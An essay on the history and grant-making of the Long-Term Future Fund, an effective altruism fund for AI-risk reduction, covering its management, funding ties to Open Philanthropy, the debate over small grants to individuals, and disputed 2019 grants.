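# The Long-Term Future Fund and the case for small, unusual grants

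## What was the Long-Term Future Fund?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that pooled donations and spent them on reducing global catastrophic risks, chiefly those from advanced artificial intelligence. It belonged to EA Funds, a donation platform for effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members look for the ways of giving and working that do the most good. From 2017 until the fund closed in August 2026, its managers made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total, many of them to people working alone or to new projects.

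The LTFF had close ties to two larger organisations. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity registered in Britain and the United States, set up the fund, ran the legal checks on its grants and paid out the money. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. The LTFF's founders hoped the fund would pay for things Open Philanthropy could not, but an Open Philanthropy employee ran it for much of its life.

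### How a pooled fund works

A donor to a pooled fund picks a cause, gives money, and leaves the choice of recipients to someone who knows the field. Vaughan (2017), in *EA Funds beta launch*, compared the arrangement to a mutual fund. Donors could give any amount online and received one tax receipt, but their money then belonged to CEA. A fund manager recommended grants, and CEA's trustees had to approve each one before CEA paid it.

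The case for giving this way rested on the division of labour. Most donors can form a view on which problems matter most, but far fewer can tell which charities do good work on a problem, or which have a funding gap that nobody else is about to fill, because that takes up-to-date knowledge of other funders' plans. The LTFF's managers also published payout reports, which listed the grants in each round and the reasons for them, so that donors could judge the choices afterwards.

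### One manager, 2017–2018

CEA launched EA Funds at the end of February 2017 as a three-month trial, with four funds covering global health, animal welfare, the long-run future and the effective altruism movement. Nick Beckstead managed the last two. He was a program officer at Open Philanthropy and a trustee of CEA, which disclosed both posts. The other funds' managers came from Open Philanthropy or from GiveWell, a charity evaluator. CEA wrote in *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017) that it chose managers from these organisations because it respected their judgement and because they knew which grants Open Philanthropy was planning, and so where the gaps would be.

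A commenter on that first proposal asked when the money would go somewhere different if the people spending it already spent Open Philanthropy's. Vaughan replied that managers could use the fund for unusual, risky or urgent projects that might harm Open Philanthropy's reputation, or that were too small to justify its approval process. A manager who found no such projects could give to a charity that Open Philanthropy already supported. Open Philanthropy could then cut its own grant by the same amount, so the donor would in effect have added to Open Philanthropy's budget. On this reasoning, a dollar given to the fund should do at least as much good as the last dollar Open Philanthropy spent.

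In March 2017 Beckstead made the LTFF's first grant, $14,838 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a new non-profit that gave practical help to existential risk researchers. The fund made no other grants in the next sixteen months.

By then donors and onlookers had been complaining for some time. Gaensbauer (2018) made the fullest complaint in *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*, a post on the movement's online forum. More than $1 million sat unspent in the LTFF, and CEA had not delivered the updates it had promised within weeks or months. According to the fund's web page, its manager tended to back newer organisations, but Beckstead had written in April 2018 that he expected mainly to support organisations he already knew. He was not reviewing unsolicited proposals from small new projects, because he lacked the time to vet them and thought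 that badly vetted projects could do harm. He sent such applicants to EA Grants, a separate CEA programme, but Gaensbauer pointed out that it was closed to applications, with no date for reopening. Gaensbauer urged donors to stop giving to both of Beckstead's funds until something changed.

Beckstead replied that he could make most of the grants he wanted through Open Philanthropy, which had far more money, so he had put his attention there. The 2017 commenter had predicted more or less this. But a job at Open Philanthropy cannot be the whole explanation, because Lewis Bollard also worked there and had paid out about $750,000 from the animal welfare fund that spring. In the statement that CEA (2018) published in August, Beckstead added that Open Philanthropy's spending in his areas had grown faster than he expected and left him fewer gaps to fill.

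His last grants went out that same month. From the LTFF he gave $917,002 to four established organisations:

- $488,994 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend
- $174,021 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills
- $162,537 to CEA, for a project to promote academic research on global priorities
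- $91,450 to 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser

Beckstead thought that these groups were much less short of money than they used to be. He wrote in EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) that he had suggested they spend the grants on saving staff time, for instance through better electronics or childcare, but had left them free to do otherwise. That may well have been a sensible use of the money, but it was very different from the unusual and risky projects described in the launch announcement.

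### The committee takes over

The change of management was under way before the July complaint. Beckstead told CEA in April that he wanted to step down, and the search for successors began in late May. In its August update, CEA admitted that it had put EA Funds aside earlier in the year in favour of other projects, and said it regretted not communicating more about this. It also gave up one of its founding assumptions, that managers from GiveWell and Open Philanthropy would easily find good grants their employers were reluctant to make. Beckstead recommended successors who could not make most of their grants by other means.

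That autumn, in *Announcing new EA Funds management teams*, CEA handed the LTFF to a committee of five. Matt Fallshaw, an entrepreneur who worked part-time at MIRI, chaired it. The other members were Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, alongside Jonas Vollmer of the EA Foundation. CEA expected a team to put more work into each grant, write fuller explanations and hear of more projects through its members' contacts. It saw deadlock as the main danger, and each team worked out its own voting method. The fund would hold three grant rounds a year on fixed dates. When a reader commented that the community had foreseen these problems long before, CEA acknowledged that donor feedback had largely inspired the changes.

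Most fund managers held other jobs, partly by design. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* describes a policy of relying on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work the fund supported.

The committee's first grant round, in November 2018, was hurried and totalled $95,500. More than 50 small projects still applied, and the managers would have liked to fund about $250,000 of their requests. From this they estimated, in EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018), that they could find about $800,000 a year of small projects worth backing. If small projects took 40% of the money and established organisations 60%, the fund could spend about $2 million a year.

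### The April 2019 round

The next round was the committee's first at full size. Applications had been open for about a month when an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived, and the managers reopened them for two more weeks. They chose grants through a mix of independent votes and discussion, and recommended 23, worth $923,150 in total. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists every recipient, amount and purpose. The recommendations are grouped by purpose below.

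| Purpose | Grants | Total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research by individuals | 8 | $260,000 | Alex Turner, AI alignment thesis, $30,000; Lucius Caviola, postdoctoral work at Harvard, $50,000 |
| Retraining and study | 2 | $35,000 | Orpheus Lummis, self-study before a doctorate, $10,000; AI Safety Camp, $25,000 |
| Forecasting tools | 3 | $167,000 | Anthony Aguirre, expansion of the prediction site Metaculus, $70,000; Ozzie Gooen, forecasting infrastructure, $70,000 |
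| Events | 2 | $44,150 | Tessa Alexanian, biosecurity summit, $26,250; Alex Lintz, AI governance careers workshop, $17,900 |
| Community projects | 3 | $100,000 | Vyacheslav Matyuhin, a meeting place for effective altruists and rationalists, $50,000 |
| Video and books | 2 | $67,000 | Robert Miles, videos on AI alignment, $39,000 |
| Established organisations | 3 | $250,000 | CFAR, $150,000; MIRI, $50,000; Ought, $50,000 |

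Ought was a non-profit that tried to apply ideas from alignment research to practical products. It and the other two organisations received 27% of the money, compared with the 60% assumed in the November estimate. The remaining 20 grants ranged from $10,000 to $70,000, with a median of $30,000, and several covered someone's living costs for a period. Turner, for example, was a third-year doctoral student in computer science who supported himself by teaching. He asked for funding to take one or more terms off teaching and work on ways of measuring and limiting how much an AI system changes its surroundings. Lummis wanted time to read textbooks, build standard machine-learning algorithms from scratch and join a local AI safety reading group.

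The fund under Beckstead probably would not have made grants like these, because he had declined to look at unsolicited proposals from projects of one or two people. The committee had now devoted most of a round to such projects. Several recipients had little track record, and readers of the payout report soon disputed some of the choices.

The round also shows that CEA could and did refuse grants. It paid 21 of the 23, totaling $875,150. It turned down $20,000 for Lauren Lee, who proposed to help people in the movement avoid burnout, because the request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in the following round, but CEA declined that too because it fell outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor funded the project instead. Another private donor paid for Mikhail Yagudin's $28,000 project to give books to mathematics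 olympiad participants before CEA had decided whether to fund it.

### Who paid, and how much

The fund had no minimum gift and drew on many individual donors, but a few large sums mattered a great deal. Beckstead attributed the 2018 rise in its balance to an influx of cryptocurrency donations. The surprise gift of 2019 equalled more than three quarters of what the committee recommended in April. In 2021 the fund received $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021).

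Open Philanthropy also recommended two grants totalling $3.15 million to EA Funds, partly for running costs and partly for the LTFF and a sister fund to pass on. Asya Bergal, who became chair of the LTFF in February 2021, joined Open Philanthropy two months later and held both positions for more than two years. In August 2023 EA Funds announced that it and Open Philanthropy would separate. It said that most of the LTFF's money had come from other sources, but that over the previous year Open Philanthropy had supplied a substantial part of the fund's budget and covered all of EA Funds' operating costs.

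Bergal planned to step down as chair that October. Instead of a fixed grant, Open Philanthropy offered $2 for every $1 that others gave over six months, up to $3.5 million for the LTFF. This would make the fund only partly independent, since two thirds of any matched money would still come from Open Philanthropy, but outside donors would now determine how much Open Philanthropy gave.

EA Funds separated from CEA in 2020, although both remained part of the same parent charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation. By the time the LTFF closed, its grants were again going through CEA.

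The fund spent about $1.5 million a year in the committee's early period. Its April and August 2019 rounds totalled $1.29 million, and it spent $1.4 million in all of 2020, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021). In 2022 spending rose to about $10 million across about 250 grants, according to Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (2023). A reply in the same discussion estimated that a year's grants took the labour of around 1.5 full-time staff. The payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 327 grants and $12.16 million paid in the sixteen months from January 2022 to April 2023, over a third of everything the fund ever spent. The fund accepted 37% of applications in that period, or half of those that passed a quick first screening.

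When EA Funds announced a successor fund in August 2026, it reported that the Long-Term Future Fund had made 820-odd grants in all, totaling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each on average. The average was about $40,000 both in the April 2019 recommendations and in 2022, when the fund was spending roughly seven times as much a year as in 2020. The managers had grown the fund by making many more grants of about the same size.

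## Why would a large funder miss good small projects?

Oliver Habryka gave the fund's fullest explanation of why Open Philanthropy would miss good small projects, despite having far more money than the LTFF and a full-time staff to spend it. He thought small projects had trouble getting funded because Open Philanthropy's grants were too big for them and private donors had practical reasons not to pay individuals.

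### The gap Habryka saw

The fund's application form invited small teams and individuals who needed less money than other grant-makers usually gave. *Long Term Future Fund application is closing this Friday* put the amount at more than $10,000 but less than about $100,000. After a surprise donation in February 2019 brought the budget to about $1.2 million, the managers also invited larger teams, new organisations and projects that would need money for several years, as well as many more small projects (*Major Donation*, 2019).

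Habryka explained the reasoning in the Long-Term Future Fund's (2020) question session on the EA Forum in December 2020, after a reader asked why all but one of the November grants had gone to individuals.

Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants of less than about $300,000. Someone who wants to try out a research idea for a few months may need a tenth of that. Private donors could afford this, but many disliked giving to individuals and new projects, which often lack charity status, so donations to them get no tax relief. CEA, a charity, had set up a way to pay individuals, so donors to the fund could support one person's research and still get tax relief. It was still hard to know whom to back, because newcomers have little track record. But the fund's managers had wide networks and could quickly find references from people who had worked with an applicant.

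At least one reader who expected to have a large amount to give confirmed the point about tax. This donor would have liked to choose the recipients personally, but said the need for tax relief ruled out most ways of doing so.

Habryka favoured small projects partly because other funders were already paying for the large ones. He wrote that without Open Philanthropy or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on existential risk, much more of the LTFF's money would go to established organisations. This part of his case would have weakened if Open Philanthropy had started making many $30,000 grants.

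Habryka had other reasons that did not depend on Open Philanthropy. Much of the research he cared about suited people working alone or in very small teams, much as academic funders support individual scholars. The fund's managers were also better at judging people than organisations. Habryka doubted that they could assess a new organisation that had grown to a budget of $1 million a year well enough to justify giving it even $500,000 annually. Three grants of that size would also have used up almost all of the fund's budget. He wanted the fund to act more like a venture investor, which backs projects early and hands them on to larger funders later.

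### What it costs to make a small grant

Habryka did not explain in 2020 why Open Philanthropy kept to large grants, but one reason may be that it had too few staff to assess many small ones. The year before, in the discussion of the April 2019 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) published, he had estimated that Open Philanthropy had 15 to 20 people assessing grants and gave away at least $100 million a year, or at least $5 million for each assessor. To spend that in grants of $30,000, the median for the small projects in the April round, each assessor would have had to approve three or four every week.

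Every grant also has costs that barely depend on its size. Habryka estimated that CEA needed about one and a half staff to process grants. He valued their time mostly at what they could have earned elsewhere, which came to $252,000 a year. With fewer than 100 grants a year, the overhead averaged $2,000 to $3,000 per grant. He guessed that one extra grant would cost less, perhaps $1,000 to $2,000. A commenter objected that most of those forgone earnings would never have gone to charity, and used a narrower method to estimate the annual total at $112,500, or a little over $1,100 per grant.

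Habryka allowed at least five hours on top of the average overhead, and often ten, to vet an applicant whom nobody on the committee knew. That time went to interviews, references and a closer look at the plan. Without this vetting, he expected the average grant to do more harm than good. The table applies his average overhead and vetting time to grants of two sizes.

| | $10,000 grants | One $300,000 grant |
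|---|---|---|
| Overhead as a share of the grant | 20–30% | 0.7–1% |
| Vetting time per $1,000 given | 30–60 minutes | 1–2 minutes |
| Total overhead to give away $300,000 | $60,000–$90,000 | $2,000–$3,000 |
| Total vetting to give away $300,000 | 150–300 hours | 5–10 hours |

The comparison understates the vetting needed for the large grant, which should get a closer look. But even 50 hours of vetting would be only ten minutes per $1,000. The figures are also CEA's, not Open Philanthropy's, although a larger organisation would probably not find it much easier to check a stranger's references.

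Nick Beckstead, then the sole manager, explained in CEA's *EA Funds* (2018) that the original plan assumed the role would take little extra time. He chose not to spend more time searching for projects outside Open Philanthropy's reach, so his failure to find many is only weak evidence that few existed.

The LTFF had the same problem. Habryka said that the committee sometimes had no time to assess applicants whose plans looked good and turned them down, which probably explained why people the managers already knew did well. He estimated that vetting strangers properly would have added 250 to 500 hours of work to a one-month round, and nearly all the committee's members had other jobs. His own network did extend beyond his acquaintances, since he had never dealt directly with about six of the grantees he wrote up in April 2019. CEA had also chosen managers who knew different people, and only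 Habryka lived full-time in the San Francisco Bay Area. But the LTFF could still miss a stranger with no mutual contacts as easily as Open Philanthropy could.

The fund itself had a minimum grant of $10,000 and rejected some applications because they asked for less. One commenter found it odd that $10,000 should be easier to get than $1,000, and expected applicants to inflate their requests. Another proposed that managers drop the minimum and add a fixed $2,000 for overhead to the cost of every grant when they compared it with the benefits. In the commenter's example, a $5,000 grant that produced $50,000 worth of benefit would then cost $7,000, which would still be an excellent use of money.

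A third commenter worried that this would give managers one more thing to weigh and push them towards applicants who were easy to assess. These drawbacks seem minor, since the managers already scored each application from −5 to +5. The proposal would have kept the valid part of the cost argument, that a very small grant has to be unusually good, without assuming that no such grant exists.

### Gleave's case for temporary support

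Adam Gleave, another fund manager, supported grants to individuals for a different reason. He thought most organisations working on AI safety could grow by only 10 to 30% a year while still training new staff properly. At that rate, an organisation of 20 people can add two to six a year, however many good candidates apply. Interest in the field had grown much faster, so organisations were turning away people who might do well.

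Employers are also cautious because dismissing someone who does not work out damages morale, so they often make no offer to a candidate who might turn out to be either excellent or poor. A grant for several months of independent research lets such a person build a portfolio, which makes them less risky to hire.

But Gleave did not want large numbers of people to work alone permanently, because he thought most would do better in an organisation, with colleagues and supervision. Before funding longer independent work, he wanted a convincing case that no organisation would suit the applicant. He expected that if employers kept growing, they would catch up with the supply of talent, most likely within three to seven years, and the share of LTFF money going to individuals would fall.

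Some of his colleagues were more willing to pay people to work outside universities and company laboratories, because they worried more about bad incentives inside them. A reader pointed out that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had started without mentors in the field. This is evidence that independent work can succeed, but Gleave's claim was about the typical researcher, and founders of successful organisations are not typical. Neither side had data comparing the output of similar people inside and outside organisations.

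The disagreement affected what the fund should do next, including how it should treat renewals. The gap Habryka described would last as long as large funders avoided small grants, whereas Gleave expected the gap he described to close. On Gleave's view, a grantee who came back year after year might be a sign that the bridge funding had failed.

### Would anyone else have paid?

Both arguments assume that the grants were counterfactual, meaning that nobody else would have funded the projects. A commenter on the April 2019 round estimated that individual donors and larger funders would have missed 20 of the 23 recommendations, worth $673,150 or 73% of the money. The commenter got this figure by counting every recommendation except those for three established organisations, CFAR, MIRI and Ought.

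The Long-Term Future Fund's own explanations of the grants show why that is too generous:

- Jacob L., who received $27,000 to build a forecasting platform for researchers, already had grants from CEA's EA Grants programme and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. He came to the LTFF because of logistical problems with other funders. Habryka did not examine the project in detail, because others had already done so.
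- AI Safety Camp, a research training event, received $25,000. EA Grants had considered paying for it too, and the two funders agreed that the LTFF should do it.
- Lucius Caviola's $50,000 covered part of a research post at Harvard. The EA Meta Fund, a sister fund for building the effective altruism movement, shared the cost.

Taking out these three leaves 17 grants and 62% of the money. Private donors also ended up paying for two more of the 20, Lauren Lee's work on burnout and Mikhail Yagudin's book giveaway. Taking those out as well leaves 15 grants and 57% of the money.

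Even this figure is rough. It may be too low, because another funder's interest does not mean that it would have paid the full amount, and the private donors may have given only because the committee had recommended the projects. It may also be too high, because nobody asked other funders about the remaining 15. The commenter also offered a "conservative" count of 16 grants and 58% of the money, but reached it by removing four grants that readers had criticised. That adjusts for doubts about quality, not for whether someone else would have paid.

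The funders in these examples were small grant-makers or individuals in the same community, not Open Philanthropy. So the examples don't contradict Habryka's claim that a large funder would have missed the projects, but they undermine the stronger claim that only the LTFF could have funded them. By contrast, the EA Meta Fund considered and declined to fund Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow that received $50,000 from the LTFF. This makes it more likely that Kocherga would not have been funded without the LTFF, but it also raises the question of whether the Meta Fund was right to decline.

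Later evidence is mixed. During the November 2020 round, several applicants received money from another source just before the managers told them the result. But Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF while working at Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2023 that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. Open Philanthropy had a programme for people changing careers by then, so a lack of programmes for individuals doesn't fully explain the low overlap.

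Bergal also warned readers not to conclude much from Open Philanthropy's failure to fund a project. Its grant-makers were extremely short of time. Open Philanthropy had only one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants and no open applications for such research, so it might well never have looked at a project it didn't fund. This strengthens the LTFF's case considerably, because the fund's applicants seem less likely to have been rejected by other funders. But Open Philanthropy could also have closed part of the funding gap by hiring more grant-makers.

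### Could the fund be a second opinion?

In 2019, Habryka gave another reason for having a separate fund. He wrote that a single grant-making body will probably miss many good opportunities, so it helps to have several bodies assess the same applications independently, provided they warn each other about possible harms. He thought each body needed at least three people, and that a team of six or more would do better to split in two.

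That benefit depends on the bodies being independent. In 2018, CEA worried about drawing its managers only from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, and the committee solved that problem for a time. But from 2021, the LTFF's chair worked at Open Philanthropy, which also became one of the fund's main funders. The EA Infrastructure Fund, the other large EA Funds committee, was in a similar position after its chair, Max Daniel, joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. Claire Zabel supervised both chairs at Open Philanthropy, sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity, and regularly advised the head of EA Funds.

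In August 2023 EA Funds published an update on "matching and distancing" that described these links and the plan to loosen them. According to the update, Open Philanthropy as an organisation knew little about the funds' activities and attached few restrictions to its money. But some fund managers had argued for giving Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either the head of EA Funds or Open Philanthropy's own evaluator thought necessary. The funds' judgment could therefore move closer to Open Philanthropy's without any instruction to do so.

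Both chairs agreed to step down, and Zabel's meetings with the head of EA Funds ended. EA Funds hoped that small projects would depend less on one funder and that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. It also wanted to pursue work that Open Philanthropy rated less highly.

Open Philanthropy offered the two-for-one match on the condition that the funds keep operating much as before. It would not match gifts from any funder that gave the two funds more than $5 million a year combined, or that appeared to spend more than $20 million a year in the wider field. Zabel explained that matching such gifts could make the funds dependent on another current major donor.

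Zabel also wrote that donors should not read the match as a strong endorsement, but gave some of the best evidence for Habryka's original claim. Zabel said the funds had supported projects that Open Philanthropy staff often thought valuable but had not come across themselves.

Independence looked likely to leave the LTFF short of money. Its managers believed they could spend $1 million a month on good projects. EA Funds expected about $120,000 a month in donations, which the match would turn into $360,000, leaving $640,000 a month of worthwhile applications without funding. Donors gave much more than that. EA Funds reported that the LTFF had used up its whole $3.5 million match by 21 December 2023. Because the match added two dollars for every dollar donated, this required $1.75 million from other donors in under five months, when EA Funds had expected $720,000 in six. Outside donors clearly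 valued the fund, though the match may have brought forward gifts they would have made later.

After 2023, the LTFF had more freedom to choose its grants, but it still relied on Open Philanthropy to fund much of the administration that made small grants possible. Open Philanthropy's *EA Funds operating expenses 2025* (2025) records two further grants totalling $602,000, mainly for the salaries of operations and grant logistics staff. When EA Funds rejoined CEA, *EA Funds and CEA are merging* told donors to expect Open Philanthropy's support for those costs to continue through CEA.

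### The case in 2024

In late 2024, one of the fund's managers restated the case qualitatively on the EA Forum. Grant size was still part of the argument, since most major funders had minimums in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants usually ran from the high hundreds of thousands into the low millions. But the manager put more weight on work that other funders avoided for reasons besides size. By then, AI companies employed many of the field's technical researchers, who might hesitate to criticise a current or future employer. The LTFF could pay people outside the companies. It could also fund controversial projects, as well as whole areas that Open Philanthropy had dropped for reasons other than their expected impact.

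The post confirmed part of Gleave's forecast. Training programmes such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, had taken over some of the work of bringing people into the field, and the fund was making fewer grants to people at the start of their careers. But it still supported individuals, and more than two thirds of a typical MATS cohort applied to the LTFF for money to continue their research. A reader asked why the fund did not leave early-career grants to Open Philanthropy and concentrate on what Open Philanthropy would not fund.

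The manager argued that the LTFF needed well over $1 million a year to do all this. At about $100,000 per person, $1 million would pay for ten people for a year: five to ten in training or changing careers, and two to five established researchers outside the companies. In the post, the manager did not claim to show that this was the best use of the money, and acknowledged that the same sum could deliver 200,000 to 250,000 bednets.

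## How much risk should the fund have taken with donors' money?

In April 2019, Habryka posted the managers' reasons for that round of grants on the EA Forum, giving donors their first full look at what the new committee meant by small, unusual grants. He wrote 15 of the 23 explanations and tried to give his real reasons, doubts included, even where other arguments would have been easier to defend. The post drew more than 180 comments. Many readers praised the openness, but others thought the managers were spending donors' money badly, and these critics kept returning to a few grants.

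### Novels for mathematics olympiads

Mikhail Yagudin asked for $28,000 to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to competitors at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad. The book is a fan novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky whose characters solve problems by forming hypotheses and testing them. It is about 2,000 pages long, and each set filled four hardback volumes. For about 650 recipients, the budget came to $43 a set, which Yagudin called an upper limit.

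In the Long-Term Future Fund's post, Habryka asked how the book affects its readers, whether olympiad competitors were the right people to receive it, and whether the team could deliver. He noted that a substantial number of leading people in the community had joined through the book, including some of the round's grantees and some of the people choosing the grants. The competitors were very able and young enough to change their plans. He thought the team was the weakest part of the case because he did not know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him, though Yagudin was working with people who had distributed the book before.

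A commenter called Morgan made the most detailed objection. Morgan saw no evidence that the grant was among the best ways to spend $28,000 on the long-term future. Morgan argued that introductory books would be cheaper and more relevant if the managers wanted to interest competitors in effective altruism, and that a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would be free. Olympiad medallists also seemed to need lessons in reasoning less than almost anyone. Morgan accepted that the fund took risks, but expected especially strong reasoning where there was no data, and thought that newcomers who read about the grant would lose faith in the whole movement.

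Habryka replied that trying to recruit school pupils into the movement would be wrong, so books arguing for the movement would have been a worse choice. Yagudin said some of the olympiad organisers had read the novel, and he doubted they would have agreed to hand out the alternatives. Ben Pace, another commenter, thought the grant was one of the safest bets in the round, because thinking clearly about large questions is a different skill from solving competition problems.

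These replies deal with the alternatives better than with the lack of evidence. Habryka reasoned from people who had joined the community, which leaves out everyone who enjoyed the novel and did nothing further. He said it had hundreds of thousands of readers, so the share it drew in may be tiny. But $28,000 was about what the fund paid to support one individual in that round, so the books might have been worth the money if they led even one or two of the 650 competitors into useful work. Nobody in the discussion estimated how likely that was.

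### A grant after burnout

Lauren Lee taught at CFAR for about two years and left in autumn 2018 after burning out. She asked for $20,000 to spend a year thinking about rationality and testing new projects, including one-to-one sessions to help people in the community avoid burnout. Her proposed measures of success included feedback forms, paying clients, and personal gains such as learning to ride a bike, which a disability had made difficult.

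Habryka argued that CFAR had never been able to pay high salaries, so its staff had little to live on if they had to stop working. He wanted people in that position to have time to recover, and he hoped Lee would write up what she had learned. He did not know her well enough to judge her work on rationality, so he relied on several people he trusted. He thought the grant was unlikely to be renewed unless she found an exciting new project.

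The bluntest critic called the grant a sinecure for someone "in the community". A more careful critic was happy for the fund to back untested newcomers, but expected firmer evidence from someone with two years' experience. This critic also wondered why a former CFAR employee would be better placed than CFAR to offer CFAR-like services. Another commenter agreed with paying for people's recovery but thought shared housing would be cheaper. The EA Hotel in Blackpool, which housed people working on effective altruist projects almost for free, cost about $7,500 per person per year.

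Habryka's view of burnout makes the grant harder to defend as a project. He expected high rates of burnout to continue for a long time, because people in these jobs worked as hard as start-up founders without the prospect of similar wealth or status. He supported people trying to stop it but did not think anyone realistically could. So the case for the grant rested mostly on Lee's recovery and her writing. It may be reasonable for a community to pay for these, but that is closer to a benefit for former staff than to a risky bet on the long-term future.

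### A housemate's research

Connor Flexman's $20,000 grant was for independent research with John Salvatier, who was looking for ways to pass skills between experts in different fields. Habryka listed his reservations at the start. The committee was relying mainly on his recommendation, he and Flexman lived in the same group house, and he had seen no evidence of Flexman's competence that an outsider could check.

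Habryka went ahead because he and others he had consulted thought Flexman could become a strong generalist researcher, and because Salvatier had strongly recommended him. Salvatier had asked for money to hire Flexman, but Habryka gave the grant to Flexman directly so that Flexman could move to other research if the collaboration did not work out.

Critics found the purpose too vague, and one said that grant-makers should not fund their friends. When a reader asked what Flexman had done before, Habryka mentioned managing money for a small hedge fund, research at Brown University and good scores in forecasting tournaments. An outsider could have checked some of this, so it would have been more useful in the original explanation.

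Of the three, the fund paid only Flexman, because CEA declined Lee's grant and a private donor bought the books. Those two grants account for the whole $48,000 difference between what the managers recommended and what CEA paid, according to EA Funds' final list.

### Conflicts of interest and personal networks

Grants other than Flexman's also involved personal connections. Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 for Anand Srinivasan, with whom he had co-founded a software company. Habryka recommended the biggest grant of the round, $150,000 for CFAR, which was technically his employer and provided operational support to LessWrong, the online forum on reasoning and AI that he worked on. The managers disclosed all these connections, and Zhu said that researchers at MIRI would assess Srinivasan's work.

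Disclosing a conflict of interest lets donors discount a recommendation, but it does not add a second person's judgement. Habryka said that managers abstained from scoring applications when they had a conflict. If he abstained on Flexman's, his colleagues were still relying mostly on what he told them.

Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds by then, said in the Long-Term Future Fund's December 2020 question session that he thought some of the April 2019 grants had not been good and some of the criticism had been right. He would not say which grants he meant, to avoid harming the recipients. He said that donors had suspected some conflicts of interest that did not exist or that the fund had handled properly, but he could recall one that it may have handled badly.

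One commenter had a broader complaint about who got funded, and wanted a fund where living near a grant-maker, or otherwise knowing one, was not a key part of getting money. Habryka answered that applicants did not need to know a manager, but it helped a good deal if someone the managers trusted vouched for them. One applicant had a referral from the economist Tyler Cowen, with whom Habryka had exchanged emails once. Habryka counted the referral in the applicant's favour because Cowen had shown good judgement in public, but gave it less weight because he did not know how freely Cowen gave referrals.

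Checking references took much less time than vetting a stranger, which took five to ten hours. Habryka also thought references were often better evidence than an interview, because applicants do their best to seem competent in interviews. He would learn more by working on a problem with someone for a few hours. He extended this reasoning when he explained a $30,000 grant to Tegan McCaslin, a researcher who had just left an organisation in the field. An equally skilled outsider, he wrote, would need a few years to get to know the community and earn its trust, so it was cheaper to help McCaslin find a new place in it.

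A commenter suggested judging proposals without knowing who had written them. This would have prevented favouritism, but the managers could not have used references, and most of the plans depended heavily on the skill of the person carrying them out.

The managers could also judge people by their public writing. In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a comment on the August 2019 round, a reader named several people whose LessWrong posts on AI safety they found impressive, including John Wentworth, Steve Byrnes and Evan Hubinger. The reader wondered why the managers' choices were so different. The managers did sometimes use such evidence, as when Habryka based his case for Alex Turner partly on textbook reviews Turner had posted on LessWrong.

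Simple favouritism does not explain the round very well, since the most heavily criticised grant went to a stranger with no strong endorsement. The argument for references shows only that they help managers choose among people their contacts know. Managers find out when a well-recommended grantee disappoints, but rarely learn that a stranger they rejected would have done well, so relying on references will tend to look better than it is.

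### The price of explaining

Some readers worried more about the comments than about the grants. One pointed out that Habryka now had to defend each of his explanations, sometimes against rude critics, and that other grant-makers would learn to publish less. Another predicted that people would become less willing to join such committees or answer questions, and that applicants would refuse to have their evaluations discussed in public.

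They had a point about the worst comments. A commenter called anoneaagain described Robert Miles's $39,000 grant as money for "unsuccessful youtube videos", though Miles's videos on the channel Computerphile often had more than 100,000 views. The same commenter mocked Lee's wish to learn to ride a bike and did not mention the disability.

Habryka was more relaxed about gut reactions than his defenders. He wanted readers to feel free to share one before they could turn it into a policy proposal, as long as they presented it as a reaction. But he did not think readers could tell much about a grant's likely impact from how weird it seemed. He thought weirdness was the best predictor of whether the movement's big funders would turn a project down, and that this did a great deal of harm. One reader replied that a sense of weirdness protects people from bad ideas whose faults they cannot yet put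 into words.

A year later Habryka's explanations had become shorter. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) he said the pandemic had disrupted his plans to write longer ones, and that he was spending less time on the fund because he had become less excited about what it could add. He did not blame the commenters, and soon after the 2019 discussion he had said he was quite happy with how it went, so there is little sign that harsh comments drove him away.

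### How the managers voted

The committee's voting rules also affected how much risk it took. In April 2019 the managers and two advisers each scored every application from −5 to +5, mostly without consulting each other. They then met by video to discuss every application that at least one of them liked, and changed their scores as they talked. Nearly all the approved grants had at least two fairly strong supporters.

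Some managers disliked the results because they felt the method favoured applications that everyone thought were vaguely good but nobody was excited about. An invented example shows how this can happen.

| | Scores from five managers | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Project B | 5, 5, 0, 0, −1 | 1.8 | 5 |

A committee with money for only one project could fund the one with the highest average rating or the one with the highest rating from any single member. The second rule makes sense if a few great successes produce most of the value, because the early signs of a great success may be visible only to someone who knows the subject well. But it also gives more power to a member who is badly wrong or is backing a friend.

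Late in the round, the managers tried a compromise. Each could propose how to spend 15% of the budget, mostly at their own discretion, unless a colleague vetoed the grant. Each could also propose grants for a further 45%, and the committee added these up until the money ran out. Either of the two keen managers could have funded project B from their 15%, unless the manager who scored it −1 objected strongly enough to veto it.

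The new rule added one grant and removed another, but otherwise left the list roughly the same. The managers had already spent weeks discussing the applications and adjusting their scores, so they may have disagreed too little by then for the rule to make much difference.

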